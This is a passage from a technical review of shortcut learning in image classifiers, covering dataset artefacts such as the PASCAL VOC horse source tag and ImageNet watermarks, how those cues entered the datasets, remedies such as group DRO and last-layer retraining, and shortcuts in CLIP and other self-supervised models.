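Removing the skull from the scans raised accuracy by about ten points, while removing the grey tones from the stripped scans made little difference. At the lowest threshold, a stripped scan is close to a silhouette of the brain, yet the network was right 78% of the time. The heatmaps were also brightest near the edge of the brain.

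These results show that the network could work from shape alone, but not that it was using a spurious correlation. As the paper points out, Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use this shrinkage in diagnosis. A brain's outline can therefore contain real evidence of the disease. The preparation software fits every brain to a standard template, but the researchers say this doesn't fully remove the effects of shrinkage.

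The ten-point gain has other possible explanations. The researchers adjusted the network's design to suit the stripped greyscale scans, which may have put the whole-head versions at a disadvantage. A scan without a skull also contains less irrelevant material for the network to learn to ignore. Although the study's 1,980 scans are a large number for this kind of research, its 15% test set contains only about 54 people, so small differences between versions are weak evidence.

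The evidence in the Alzheimer's case is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. Researchers could test whether the network relied on an artefact by skull-stripping the same scans with different software and checking whether its answers change, or by trying it on scans from another collection. The researchers expect their findings to hold in other groups of patients, but they tested only scans from ADNI.

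## How did these cues get into the datasets?

Most of the cues found in existing datasets came from ordinary decisions about where to get pictures, which ones to keep and how to prepare them. These decisions are easiest to trace in PASCAL VOC 2007, because its makers described their procedure in detail.

### How the source tag got into PASCAL VOC

Everingham and colleagues wanted photographs that nobody had taken or chosen for research on object recognition. Their 2006 edition had included pictures that Microsoft researchers took to show particular objects, and those objects tended to be large, well lit and central. For the 2007 edition, they used only photographs from Flickr and let a program choose them. They called the result very "unbiased", because the photographers had no such research in mind.

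The program searched Flickr for a list of words for each class. The 22 words for horses include "paddock", "farrier", "dressage", "steeplechase" and "racehorse". The organisers used varied words to get pictures of objects in their usual surroundings as well as close-ups. They needed search words because random Flickr pictures mostly showed people at parties.

For each search, the program requested 100,000 matches from Flickr, downloaded one at random, and then searched for another randomly chosen word. It did not limit the number of pictures from one photographer.

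This procedure favours photographs that match rare words. Suppose a class has K search words, all equally likely, and word k has n_k matches. The chance that a download picks a particular photograph is then

P = (1/K) Σ_k 1/n_k

where the sum covers only the words that match the photograph. If "horse" had 100,000 matches and "dressage" 2,000 (invented numbers), a photograph that matched only "dressage" would be 50 times as likely to come up as one that matched only "horse". Someone who had uploaded 1,000 dressage pictures would supply half of the downloads for that word.

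Some Flickr users also upload far more than others. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) cites an analysis showing this pattern in YFCC100M, a later collection from Flickr. The archive behind the source tag was probably a heavy contributor.

The organisers then removed duplicates and near duplicates, such as copies of a photograph with different compression. Photographs of different horses are not near duplicates, even if they have the same mark in the corner, so they stayed in the dataset.

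Next, annotators looked at 44,269 of the 500,000 downloaded pictures and kept 9,963. They discarded pictures that contained none of the twenty kinds of object, or that they couldn't label completely and confidently. This step may have increased the tag's share, because searches for "jump", "cart" or "trial" probably returned many pictures without a horse, whereas a specialist archive's pictures nearly always show one clearly.

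The labelling was careful. The annotators worked together at the University of Leeds with written guidelines, and an organiser checked every annotation. By the time the paper appeared, users had reported only one error, a missing viewpoint label. But the annotators' task was to mark twenty kinds of object, and a copyright mark isn't one of them. The mark looks suspicious only when someone compares many pictures and notices that it appears in pictures of horses but not of cows.

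### What the makers noticed

Everingham and colleagues discovered that their collection method had given the dataset an unusual number of Christmas trees and winter scenes. They ran their searches in January 2007, and Flickr listed the newest matches first. For the 2008 edition, they added a random date to each search.

Everingham and colleagues also came close to finding the source tag. In the 2007 competition, programs also had to locate objects within pictures, and the best score for horses was 33.5, compared with 24.0 for cats, the next-best animal. Everingham and colleagues suggest that unwanted regularities may explain the horse result, because many of the horse pictures came from one photographer at one gymkhana (a riding competition). They don't mention a mark on these pictures. The gymkhana pictures may well be the tagged ones, since Lapuschkin and colleagues traced the tags to a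 single horse archive, but this is a guess.

The organisers expected the random dates to help with this problem too. Random dates should help with a photographer who uploads hundreds of pictures after one event, but less with an archive that adds a few every weekend. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues still acknowledge "some bias due to keyword-based image collection" in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, their slides covering the 2008 edition.

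The change in method also affects the comparison of the two horse classifiers. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, reports that every edition up to 2008 was an entirely new dataset, while each later one added pictures to the previous years' pictures. The 2012 edition, which the researchers used to adapt the deep network, therefore seems to build on the 2008 collection rather than the 2007 one. That makes it more likely that the tag was rarer in the network's training pictures.

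### ImageNet's search engines

ImageNet's makers also collected pictures by searching for words, but on a much larger scale. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) describes the full collection as 14 million images from search engines. Paid online workers then checked the results for each class and kept the pictures that showed the right object.

Watermarks could have entered the datasets through image searches. A search for cartons or apples returns pictures from shops and photo agencies as well as private ones, and businesses often watermark theirs. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, recommend using several search engines from several countries to make a dataset more varied, and cite ImageNet as an example. For a product such as a carton, this could also bring in many pictures from a few Chinese sellers. That is a plausible explanation for the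 Chinese characters on the cartons, but not an established one. The workers' check would not have removed these pictures, because they do show cartons.

### Sorting the cases by cause

The table groups the main cases by their most likely cause. Researchers have rarely traced a cue to its origin, so most causes are inferred from what the pictures show. The tank story is missing because nobody has produced its dataset.

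| Dataset | Class | Cue | Likely cause | How researchers found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | Horse | Source tag | One supplier serving one class | Heatmaps |
| ImageNet | Carton | Chinese watermark | One supplier, or a few, serving one class | Sorted heatmaps |
| ImageNet | Granny Smith | Photo agency's watermark | One supplier serving one class | Altering pictures until the network saw an apple |
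| PASCAL VOC 2007 | Boat | Water | Photographers' habits | Heatmaps |
| ImageNet | White shark | Diver's cage | Photographers' habits | Altering pictures until the network saw a shark |
| ImageNet | Hummingbird | Feeder | Photographers' habits | Searching the network's internal values |
| ImageNet | Freight car | Graffiti | Photographers' habits | Searching the network's internal values |
| X-rays from two hospitals | Pneumonia | Signs of the hospital | Pooling of institutions | Testing at other hospitals |
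| COVID-19 X-rays | COVID-19 | Markers, position of the shoulders | Pooling of institutions | Testing on a second dataset, then editing images |
| Camera traps | Animals | Scenery | Pooling of cameras | Testing at new locations |
| Dietterich's insects | 54 kinds of insects | Bubbles | Pooling of photo sessions | Heatmap |
| ChestX-ray14 | Collapsed lung | Chest drain | Trace of treatment | A radiologist's review of mistakes |
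| Skin lesions | Melanoma | Surgical ink | Trace of treatment | Testing with and without ink |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | Benign | Coloured patch | Trace of care, or one supplier | Comparing the classes, heatmaps |
| PASCAL VOC | Aeroplane | Blue padding | Preprocessing | Sorted heatmaps |
| Brain scans (ADNI) | Alzheimer's disease | Edge left by removing the skull | Preprocessing | Training on altered scans |
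| Wolves and huskies | Wolf | Snow | Deliberate selection | They planted it |

### Does the sorting hold?

The first cause in the table, one supplier serving one class, is a special case of pooling. In both, pictures from different sources look different, and the sources contribute unequally to the classes. Let y be the label, c the cue and s the source of a picture. If the cue has nothing to do with the label within any one source, then

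P(c | y) = Σ_s P(c | s) · P(s | y)

A cue that comes from an image's source can predict the label only if the mix of sources differs between labels. The horse archive supplied about 20% of the horse pictures and apparently none of the other pictures. When researchers combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia cases and 20% of the rest. In the first COVID-19 dataset, the two classes had no source in common.

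A source can be a single camera, as with the camera traps, or a single photo session, as with the insects, rather than an institution. Even such small differences can show up in the images. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes an earlier study that cut a small, seemingly blank piece of background from each picture in several object datasets. Given only these pieces, classifiers still named the object more often than chance. They were more accurate on pictures taken in controlled settings than on pictures from the web, perhaps because each object in a controlled collection has its own photo session.

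Some cues come from medical treatment rather than from where the images were collected. A chest drain appears in an X-ray because doctors have already found the collapsed lung and begun treating it, so drains would still correlate with collapsed lungs even if every X-ray came from the same hospital.

Photographers' habits explain only some of these cues. Boats are usually on water and freight cars often have graffiti on them, so even photographs taken at random would show both cues. The cage appears in shark photographs only because the photographer needed protection. Torralba and Efros give a purer example of habit: in a web search for "mug", almost all the mugs had their handles on the right. The source of a cue affects how long a shortcut keeps working, because most new photographs of boats will still include water, but a shark photographed from a ship will have no cage around the camera.

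Several of these cues had two causes. Preprocessing added the blue padding, but it predicted aeroplanes only because photographers usually capture them against the sky. The horse tag got in because an archive marked its pictures and the search method could draw heavily on one contributor. In the COVID-19 X-rays, pooling explains the different markers, but very ill patients may also have been X-rayed in bed, in which case their position would reflect how they were cared for. The correlation in the brain scans may not be spurious, because the outline of the brain may be a real sign of Alzheimer's disease.

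Torralba and Efros list four causes, including selection bias, where a collection contains only certain kinds of pictures, and capture bias, where photographers show an object in similar ways. A third, label bias, arises when annotators use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". Label bias is not the main problem in any of the cases in the table.

The fourth, negative set bias, is not in the table but contributes to many of the cases. The negative set is everything in the dataset that is not the object. Torralba and Efros ask how a classifier could learn to look at a boat rather than the water if the dataset has no pictures of empty lakes and rivers. Similarly, the horse tag could predict horses so well only because VOC seems to have no pictures of anything else with that tag.

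To measure this effect, they trained car detectors on six datasets and tested each one twice. Both tests used cars from the detector's own dataset, but the negative examples, pictures without cars, came from that dataset in one test and from all six in the other. With negatives from all six, the score fell from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL VOC and from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, a collection of scenes. It did not fall for ImageNet, which the researchers attribute to its large variety of negative examples. ImageNet still has gaps, as the hummingbird feeders show.

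### Can a program tell which dataset a picture comes from?

If collection methods leave traces, a program should be able to recognise which dataset a picture came from. Torralba and Efros tested this with a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 pictures from each of twelve datasets, including PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, and trained a linear classifier to name the source. It was right on 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures.

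Some of these datasets were built for different purposes, such as collecting landscapes or single objects, which would make them easy to tell apart. The researchers therefore repeated the test with only cars, cropped from five datasets. The classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and PASCAL VOC had cars from unusual angles.

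These differences also affected object recognition. Classifiers trained to find pictures of cars had an average precision of 53.4 on their own dataset and 27.5 on the others. The drop was smaller for PASCAL VOC, from 35.2 to 32.6. Everingham and colleagues had also tested the 2007 methods on pictures from the 2006 edition. All nine methods scored lower there, by 5.0 to 12.7 points, and none matched the best method trained on the 2006 pictures. The researchers suggest that methods in either year may have learned peculiarities of that year's dataset.

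Liu and He repeated the game with much larger collections that were meant to be varied. The main test used YFCC, from Flickr; CC, a set of captioned pictures from the internet; and DataComp, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a network on a million pictures from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

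People found the task much harder. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4% accuracy, even though they could look through the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked.

Liu and He also added ImageNet, a Wikipedia collection and LAION, making six collections, and tested every combination of three. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of the 20 combinations. The other four, at 62.8% to 72.1%, are the only ones that contain both DataComp and LAION. Both come from Common Crawl, so the result fits the idea that much of the difference between collections comes from the source of their pictures.

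As a control, Liu and He randomly divided YFCC pictures into three fake datasets. A network could memorise which dataset each training picture belonged to if there weren't too many pictures, but it did no better than chance on new ones. The real datasets must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new pictures.

### Content or technical traces?

Liu and He tested whether the networks were recognising technical traces such as compression rather than what the pictures show. They changed the colours, added noise, blurred the pictures or shrank them, and then trained new networks on the altered pictures. Accuracy was still 68.4% when the pictures were 32 pixels wide, and between 75% and 81% with the other changes.

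Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, went further by reducing each picture to one kind of information. They trained a new model on each version:

| What the model received | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| The original picture | 82.0 |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2 |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1 |
| A map of the kinds of object | 69.8 |
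| A long computer-written caption | 66.1 |
| A short computer-written caption | 63.8 |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| The average colour | 48.5 |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3 |

The datasets clearly differ in content, since they can be told apart by captions, which don't describe compression. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has many products on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues trace this to how the images were collected. YFCC's come from Flickr, where users upload personal photographs, while DataComp's come from web pages, which contain more advertising and graphics. DataComp's creators also selected pictures that resembled ImageNet's, which probably favoured pictures of single objects.

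Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this explanation. They noticed that the typical size of the original pictures differs between collections. Researchers scale all pictures to the same size before training, but scaling leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave their trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-made textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. The networks assigned about half of the textures of 640 by 640 pixels to CC, where that size is common.

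The researchers then shrank the pictures to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them again to weaken the traces. Networks trained on these pictures had an accuracy of 68% to 72%, down from 84% to 87%. Some of this drop may be due to lost detail rather than lost traces. But networks trained only on the difference between a picture and its rescaled copy were right about 89% of the time.

Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the datasets differ in content much less than earlier work suggested. As further evidence, they used a program to group the images by visual similarity, without dataset labels. The groups matched the three datasets only 47% of the time. But this method groups images by their most prominent similarities, which may not be the ones that separate the datasets. For example, it might separate people from buildings and miss that one dataset has more white backgrounds.

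The caption result is hard to reconcile with such a small role for content. Long captions gave 66.1% accuracy, about two thirds of the way from guessing to the accuracy with whole pictures. But Zeng and colleagues trained a new model on the captions, so they showed that the pictures contain this information, not whether, or how much, the original network relied on it. The texture test is better evidence of reliance because it used networks already trained on ordinary pictures. The datasets differ both in content and in technical features, and the networks respond at least to the technical differences.

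A network can use an image's source dataset as a shortcut to its class only when the classes come from different mixes of sources, as in the COVID-19 X-rays. It can learn to tell those sources apart even without a sign as obvious as a copyright mark.

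## Can a shortcut be removed?

Once developers know about a cue, they can greatly reduce a classifier's reliance on it, though this usually lowers accuracy on ordinary test pictures by a few points. They can do this by changing the training pictures, the way the network learns or the finished network. Cues that nobody has identified are much harder to deal with. A network that relies less on one cue may also rely more on another.

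### Changing the pictures

The simplest remedy is to discard every training picture that contains the cue, but this also discards useful examples. For the source tag, it would remove a fifth of VOC's horse pictures. Editing out the cue keeps the picture, though the edit may leave traces of its own. Developers can also add the cue to pictures of every class, so that it no longer predicts any of them.

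Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tried to remove a network's reliance on the Chinese watermark in ImageNet's pictures of cartons. They pasted a watermark onto random training pictures and retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50. Adding the watermark to all test pictures then lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 25.4 points for a network retrained on unaltered pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. The network still relied partly on the watermark. Adding it to the 50 test pictures of cartons, none of which originally had one, raised accuracy on them by 14 points, compared with 30 points for the other network.

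### Changing the trained network

Anders and colleagues, who found the carton watermark, also proposed Class Artifact Compensation, a way to make a trained network ignore such a cue. Its two versions both start with a set of pictures that contain the cue and a set that don't. The researchers got these sets by sorting heatmaps.

The next step is to model what the cue does to a picture. For a watermark, this can be done directly in the pixels:

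h(x) = (1 − a) · x + a · z

Here x is the original pixel, z is the watermark's colour at that point and a is its opacity. For something like a mannequin head, the researchers use the cue's direction v in the network's internal values, which they found with a linear classifier and scaled to length 1. They move a picture's internal values φ along it to the position of a reference point z:

h(φ) = φ + (v · z − v · φ) v

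In the augmentative version, z is the average of the pictures with the cue, so the formula adds the cue. The researchers apply it to random pictures of all classes and continue training the layers after it. The projective version instead uses the average of the pictures without the cue, so the formula removes the cue. The researchers insert this step permanently into the network, which needs no further training.

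They first tested the augmentative version on handwritten digits, where they had coloured 20% of the pictures of one digit. When every test picture had that colour, some networks' accuracy fell from about 99% to about 10%. After further training with coloured examples of all ten digits, the networks did almost as well on coloured pictures as on ordinary ones. This version also produced the ImageNet network that coped better with added Chinese characters. It clearly helped with the jigsaw pattern too, but only slightly with the mannequins and hardly at all with the garbage truck watermark.

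The tests on internal values look better, but they are partly circular because the researchers tested the network by shifting pictures along the same direction they had trained it to ignore. If the direction doesn't represent the cue well, the network can pass this test and still use the cue. This may have happened with the class "ocarina", where heatmaps showed that the network still used much of the coloured pattern it was supposed to ignore. The projective version also assumes that the direction contains nothing else useful. If the direction for mannequin heads partly represents stoles, removing it will make stoles harder to recognise.

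Bykov and colleagues tested a cruder method for networks that developers adapt to a new task. They ranked the units just before the output layer of a DenseNet-161 by how well each separated watermarked pictures from plain ones. They dropped the most sensitive units and trained a new output layer on Caltech-256, a collection with 256 kinds of object. Dropping 0.5% of the units markedly reduced the new outputs' sensitivity to Chinese characters, and dropping up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers did not measure how many wrong answers the method prevented.

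The repair that Neuhaus and colleagues proposed with Spurious ImageNet works on the outputs. Their search had split each class's output into contributions α_l(x) from different directions, and people had marked some of these directions as spurious. The repair, called SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the marked directions S_k:

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ_{l in S_k} max(α_l(x), 0)

Suppose a network gives a picture of a bee on a feeder an output of 12 for "hummingbird" and 9 for "bee", and the feeder direction contributes 5 of the 12. SpuFix subtracts this 5, which lowers the output for "hummingbird" to 7 and changes the answer to "bee". To repair a different network, the researchers look for the direction in its internal values that varies most closely with α_l across the class's training pictures.

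| Network | Spurious ImageNet score before | After SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy before (%) | After SpuFix (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

SpuFix takes almost no effort to apply, but it helps the robust network that the researchers used to find the cues far more than it helps the other networks. ConvNeXt-L and ViT-B gained much more from pretraining on ImageNet-21k than from SpuFix. According to the paper, SpuFix needs no additional labels, but this is true only because people had already screened all 1,000 classes. The test also covers only cues found in that screening, so it can't show whether a repaired network relies on other cues.

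### Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers usually evaluate changes to the training process with two tests that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water, with 95% of the birds on the expected background. The other test uses CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the shortcut is gender, because very few of the blond people are men.

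| Dataset | Group | Training pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired women | about 72,000 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired men | about 67,000 |
| CelebA | Blond women | about 23,000 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 |

(Some papers assign the Waterbirds counts to the wrong groups. The assignment here follows from Sagawa and colleagues' statement that the smallest group is waterbirds on land.)

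The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it does worst. If the test pictures have the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training pictures, a model that gets every waterbird on land wrong loses only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all training pictures. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average penalty of whichever group currently has the highest:

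θ̂ = argmin_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, n_g is the number of training pictures in group g, and ℓ is again the penalty for an answer. In practice, the algorithm also keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weight of groups with a high penalty, so their pictures have more influence on the next adjustment of the network.

Group DRO can do little if the network memorises the training pictures, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to that point, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. On Waterbirds it was 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with group DRO, although the paper's text reports no improvement. Group DRO did much better when they stopped training early or strongly penalised large weights, both of which prevent memorisation.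 With the strong weight penalty, it reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that much less training can be enough. They train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed. They then train a new last layer on validation pictures, with equal numbers from each group. They do this with ten random selections of pictures and average the resulting weights.

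The table shows both papers' results after tuning. "Equal sampling" means ordinary training in which each group supplies the same number of pictures.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 97.0 | 63.7 | 94.9 | 47.8 |
| Equal sampling | 95.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 83.3 |
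| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Ordinary training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 98.1 | 74.9 | 95.3 | 46.9 |
| Retraining the last layer | 94.2 | 92.9 | 91.3 | 88.3 |

Sampling the groups equally gives most of the improvement on its own, so knowing the groups seems to matter more than the exact method. Average accuracy falls by two to four points because the cue helps on pictures with the original mix of groups.

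Retraining the last layer can work only if the earlier layers already represent the bird, and on Waterbirds they do. Kirichenko and colleagues tested normally trained networks on images of birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the usual backgrounds. For a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, it was 94% on grey and only 38.4% on the usual backgrounds.

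These networks had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. A network trained from scratch may never learn to represent the object. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues. Retraining only the last layer, on pictures where the cues no longer matched the label, gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. Earlier layers can also hold useful information that doesn't reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore train the new classifier on features from all layers, and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

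### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has only one planted cue, but real pictures contain many. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted cues, to find out what happens when a remedy deals with only one of them. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car in front of a scene, with another object beside it. In training, the background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object. A city car usually appears in a setting such as an alley, next to an object such as a fire hydrant, while a country car might be on a forest road next to a cow. The two cues are independent, so both fail to match the car in only 0.25% of the training pictures.

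The table shows how many points of accuracy each method loses, compared with its own accuracy on the usual mix, when one or both cues don't match the car:

| Method | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
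| Last layer retrained, both cues labelled | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last layer retrained, only background labelled | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last layer retrained, only object labelled | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

When group DRO had labels only for the background, the drop in accuracy from a wrong object more than doubled. When it had labels only for the object, the drop from a wrong background doubled. Retraining the last layer had a weaker form of the same side effect. Results on images with both cues wrong improved in every case, so a researcher who checked only those images would have missed the problem.

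Alavi's mathematical model explains how both things can happen. In a simple linear classifier, the object and each cue cast a vote with a certain strength. Let s_c be the strength of the object and s_j the strength of cue j. The classifier is right if

s_c + Σ s_j (cues that match the label) − Σ s_j (cues that don't) > 0

Suppose the object has a strength of 1, the background 4 and a watermark 2. A picture with the right background and the wrong watermark scores 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, so the classifier gets it right. If a remedy removes the background's influence, the score falls to 1 − 2 = −1 and the classifier gets it wrong, because the background no longer offsets the watermark. The score in the worst case, with both cues wrong, improves from −5 to −1. In this model, removing a spurious cue's influence never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on other groups.

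The same thing happened when Alavi added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds as a second cue. Removing the network's reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was wrong. It also raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, which reached 98.2% after Alavi dealt with both cues.

Li and colleagues report the same effect on ImageNet, but the evidence is weaker. Every existing remedy they tried increased reliance on at least one of watermarks, backgrounds and surface texture, but many of the increases are tiny. For example, training on pictures with altered textures raised the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three of the 50 test pictures. Training with added watermarks raised the accuracy lost when backgrounds changed from 5.19 to 5.34 points, a difference of about six pictures in 4,050.

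To avoid the problem, Li and colleagues proposed the Last Layer Ensemble. It has a separate last layer for each kind of edit, such as changed backgrounds or added watermarks, and one for unedited pictures. A small classifier estimates which kind of edit a new picture resembles, and the method weights the last layers' answers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the losses fell to 2.1 points for a wrong background, 2.7 for a wrong object and 5.9 for both. On ImageNet, the method reduced reliance on all three cues, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 76.39% to 76.25%. The method deals only with cues that someone has listed in advance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing known shortcuts can push a model towards unknown ones, which the usual tests of a remedy won't reveal.

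### What someone has to know beforehand

| Remedy | What developers need |
| --- | --- |
| Discarding pictures or editing out the cue | A list of the training pictures that contain the cue |
| Adding the cue to all classes | A way to add the cue |
| Class Artifact Compensation | Example pictures with and without the cue |
| Dropping sensitive units | A way to add the cue to sample pictures |
| SpuFix | Directions that people have checked for each class |
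| Group DRO | A label for the cue on every training picture |
| Retraining the last layer | Labels for the cue on a smaller set of pictures |
| Last Layer Ensemble | A list of the kinds of cue and a way to edit each |

Some methods try to infer the labels. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly and treats the pictures it gets wrong as those without the usual cue. On UrbanCars, the result depended on when the brief training stopped. After one pass through the data, the network relied mostly on the background, so the method reduced reliance on the background but increased it on the object. After two passes, the opposite happened. Kirichenko and colleagues add that nearly all such methods still use labelled groups to choose their settings.

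No method can remove a shortcut without outside information. If two features both predict the label in the training pictures, the pictures alone can't show which one will keep doing so elsewhere. Newer methods get this information from other models. In Alavi's method, MD-PEEL, a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, describes the pictures that a classifier gets right with confidence and those it gets wrong or is unsure about. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "the background matters". The method then edits pictures to test each hypothesis and retrains the classifier on the edits that changed its output.

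Alavi compared this method with others, including ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method that also needs no labels for the cue. Spawrious is a set of computer-generated pictures of dogs on different backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy from Alavi's own runs, so the figures differ from those in the original papers:

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
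| Ordinary training | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 |
| ShortcutProbe, no cue labels | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| MD-PEEL, no cue labels | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 |
| Group DRO, cue labels | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 |
| Last layer retrained, cue labels | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 |

Both label-free methods can help a great deal, but ShortcutProbe gave no improvement on Spawrious and MD-PEEL failed on CelebA. MD-PEEL's main weakness was the image editor, since only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits changed land to water or the reverse. When MD-PEEL could choose from the exact edits used to build the datasets, it reached 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, better than the methods with labels. This shows it can pick the right edit from a short list, which is easier than generating one. Developers without labels also cannot directly check whether either method has worked on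 their own data, because calculating worst-group accuracy requires knowing which pictures contain the cue.

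## Do models trained on web-scale data still take shortcuts?

Models trained on web-scale data still take shortcuts, although larger ones tend to lose less accuracy when a familiar cue is missing. Most of the classifiers described so far learned from pictures that people had sorted into classes, but many newer models learn without class labels. SimCLR (2020) and Barlow Twins (2021) learn to give two altered crops of the same picture similar internal values. CLIP (2021), which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, learns to match each picture with its caption. It can then classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a polar bear" and choosing the closest. Multimodal language models combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about pictures.

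Developers often build many classifiers on one model trained on web-scale data, so a flaw in that model can spread to all of them. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD points this out in its report on a study by its own researchers.

### Text on trucks and people with fish

In that study, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images. These models don't output a class, so the researchers explained why a model treats two pictures as similar. If Φ_k(x) is the k-th internal value for picture x, the similarity of two pictures is

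y = Σ_k Φ_k(x) · Φ_k(x′)

Their method, BiLRP, uses LRP to trace each internal value back to the pixels of both pictures. It then multiplies the two results, so that each pair of regions p and q gets a share of the similarity:

R_pq = Σ_k R_p(Φ_k(x)) · R_q(Φ_k(x′))

CLIP's similarity score for two pictures of garbage trucks came largely from a text logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks. In pictures of people holding fish, all three models matched the people, and CLIP mostly matched their faces. PubMedCLIP matched chest X-rays by the text printed on them.

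To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers trained linear classifiers on each model's internal values, one for eight kinds of truck in ImageNet and one for sixteen kinds of fish. They then added the logo to every truck picture, so that it no longer indicated a garbage truck. For the fish, they kept only the pictures with people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in percent:

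| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, only with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| ResNet-50 trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo result is good evidence because the other three models were tested on the same edited pictures and lost almost no accuracy. When the researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy on pictures with the logo rose to 85.0%. Anders and colleagues had tested what seems to be the same watermark on VGG16, a network trained with labels, and found little effect.

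The fish result is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because pictures with people may be harder for other reasons. The network trained with labels also lost 2.0 points, and CLIP lost only slightly more. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, which is harder to explain this way.

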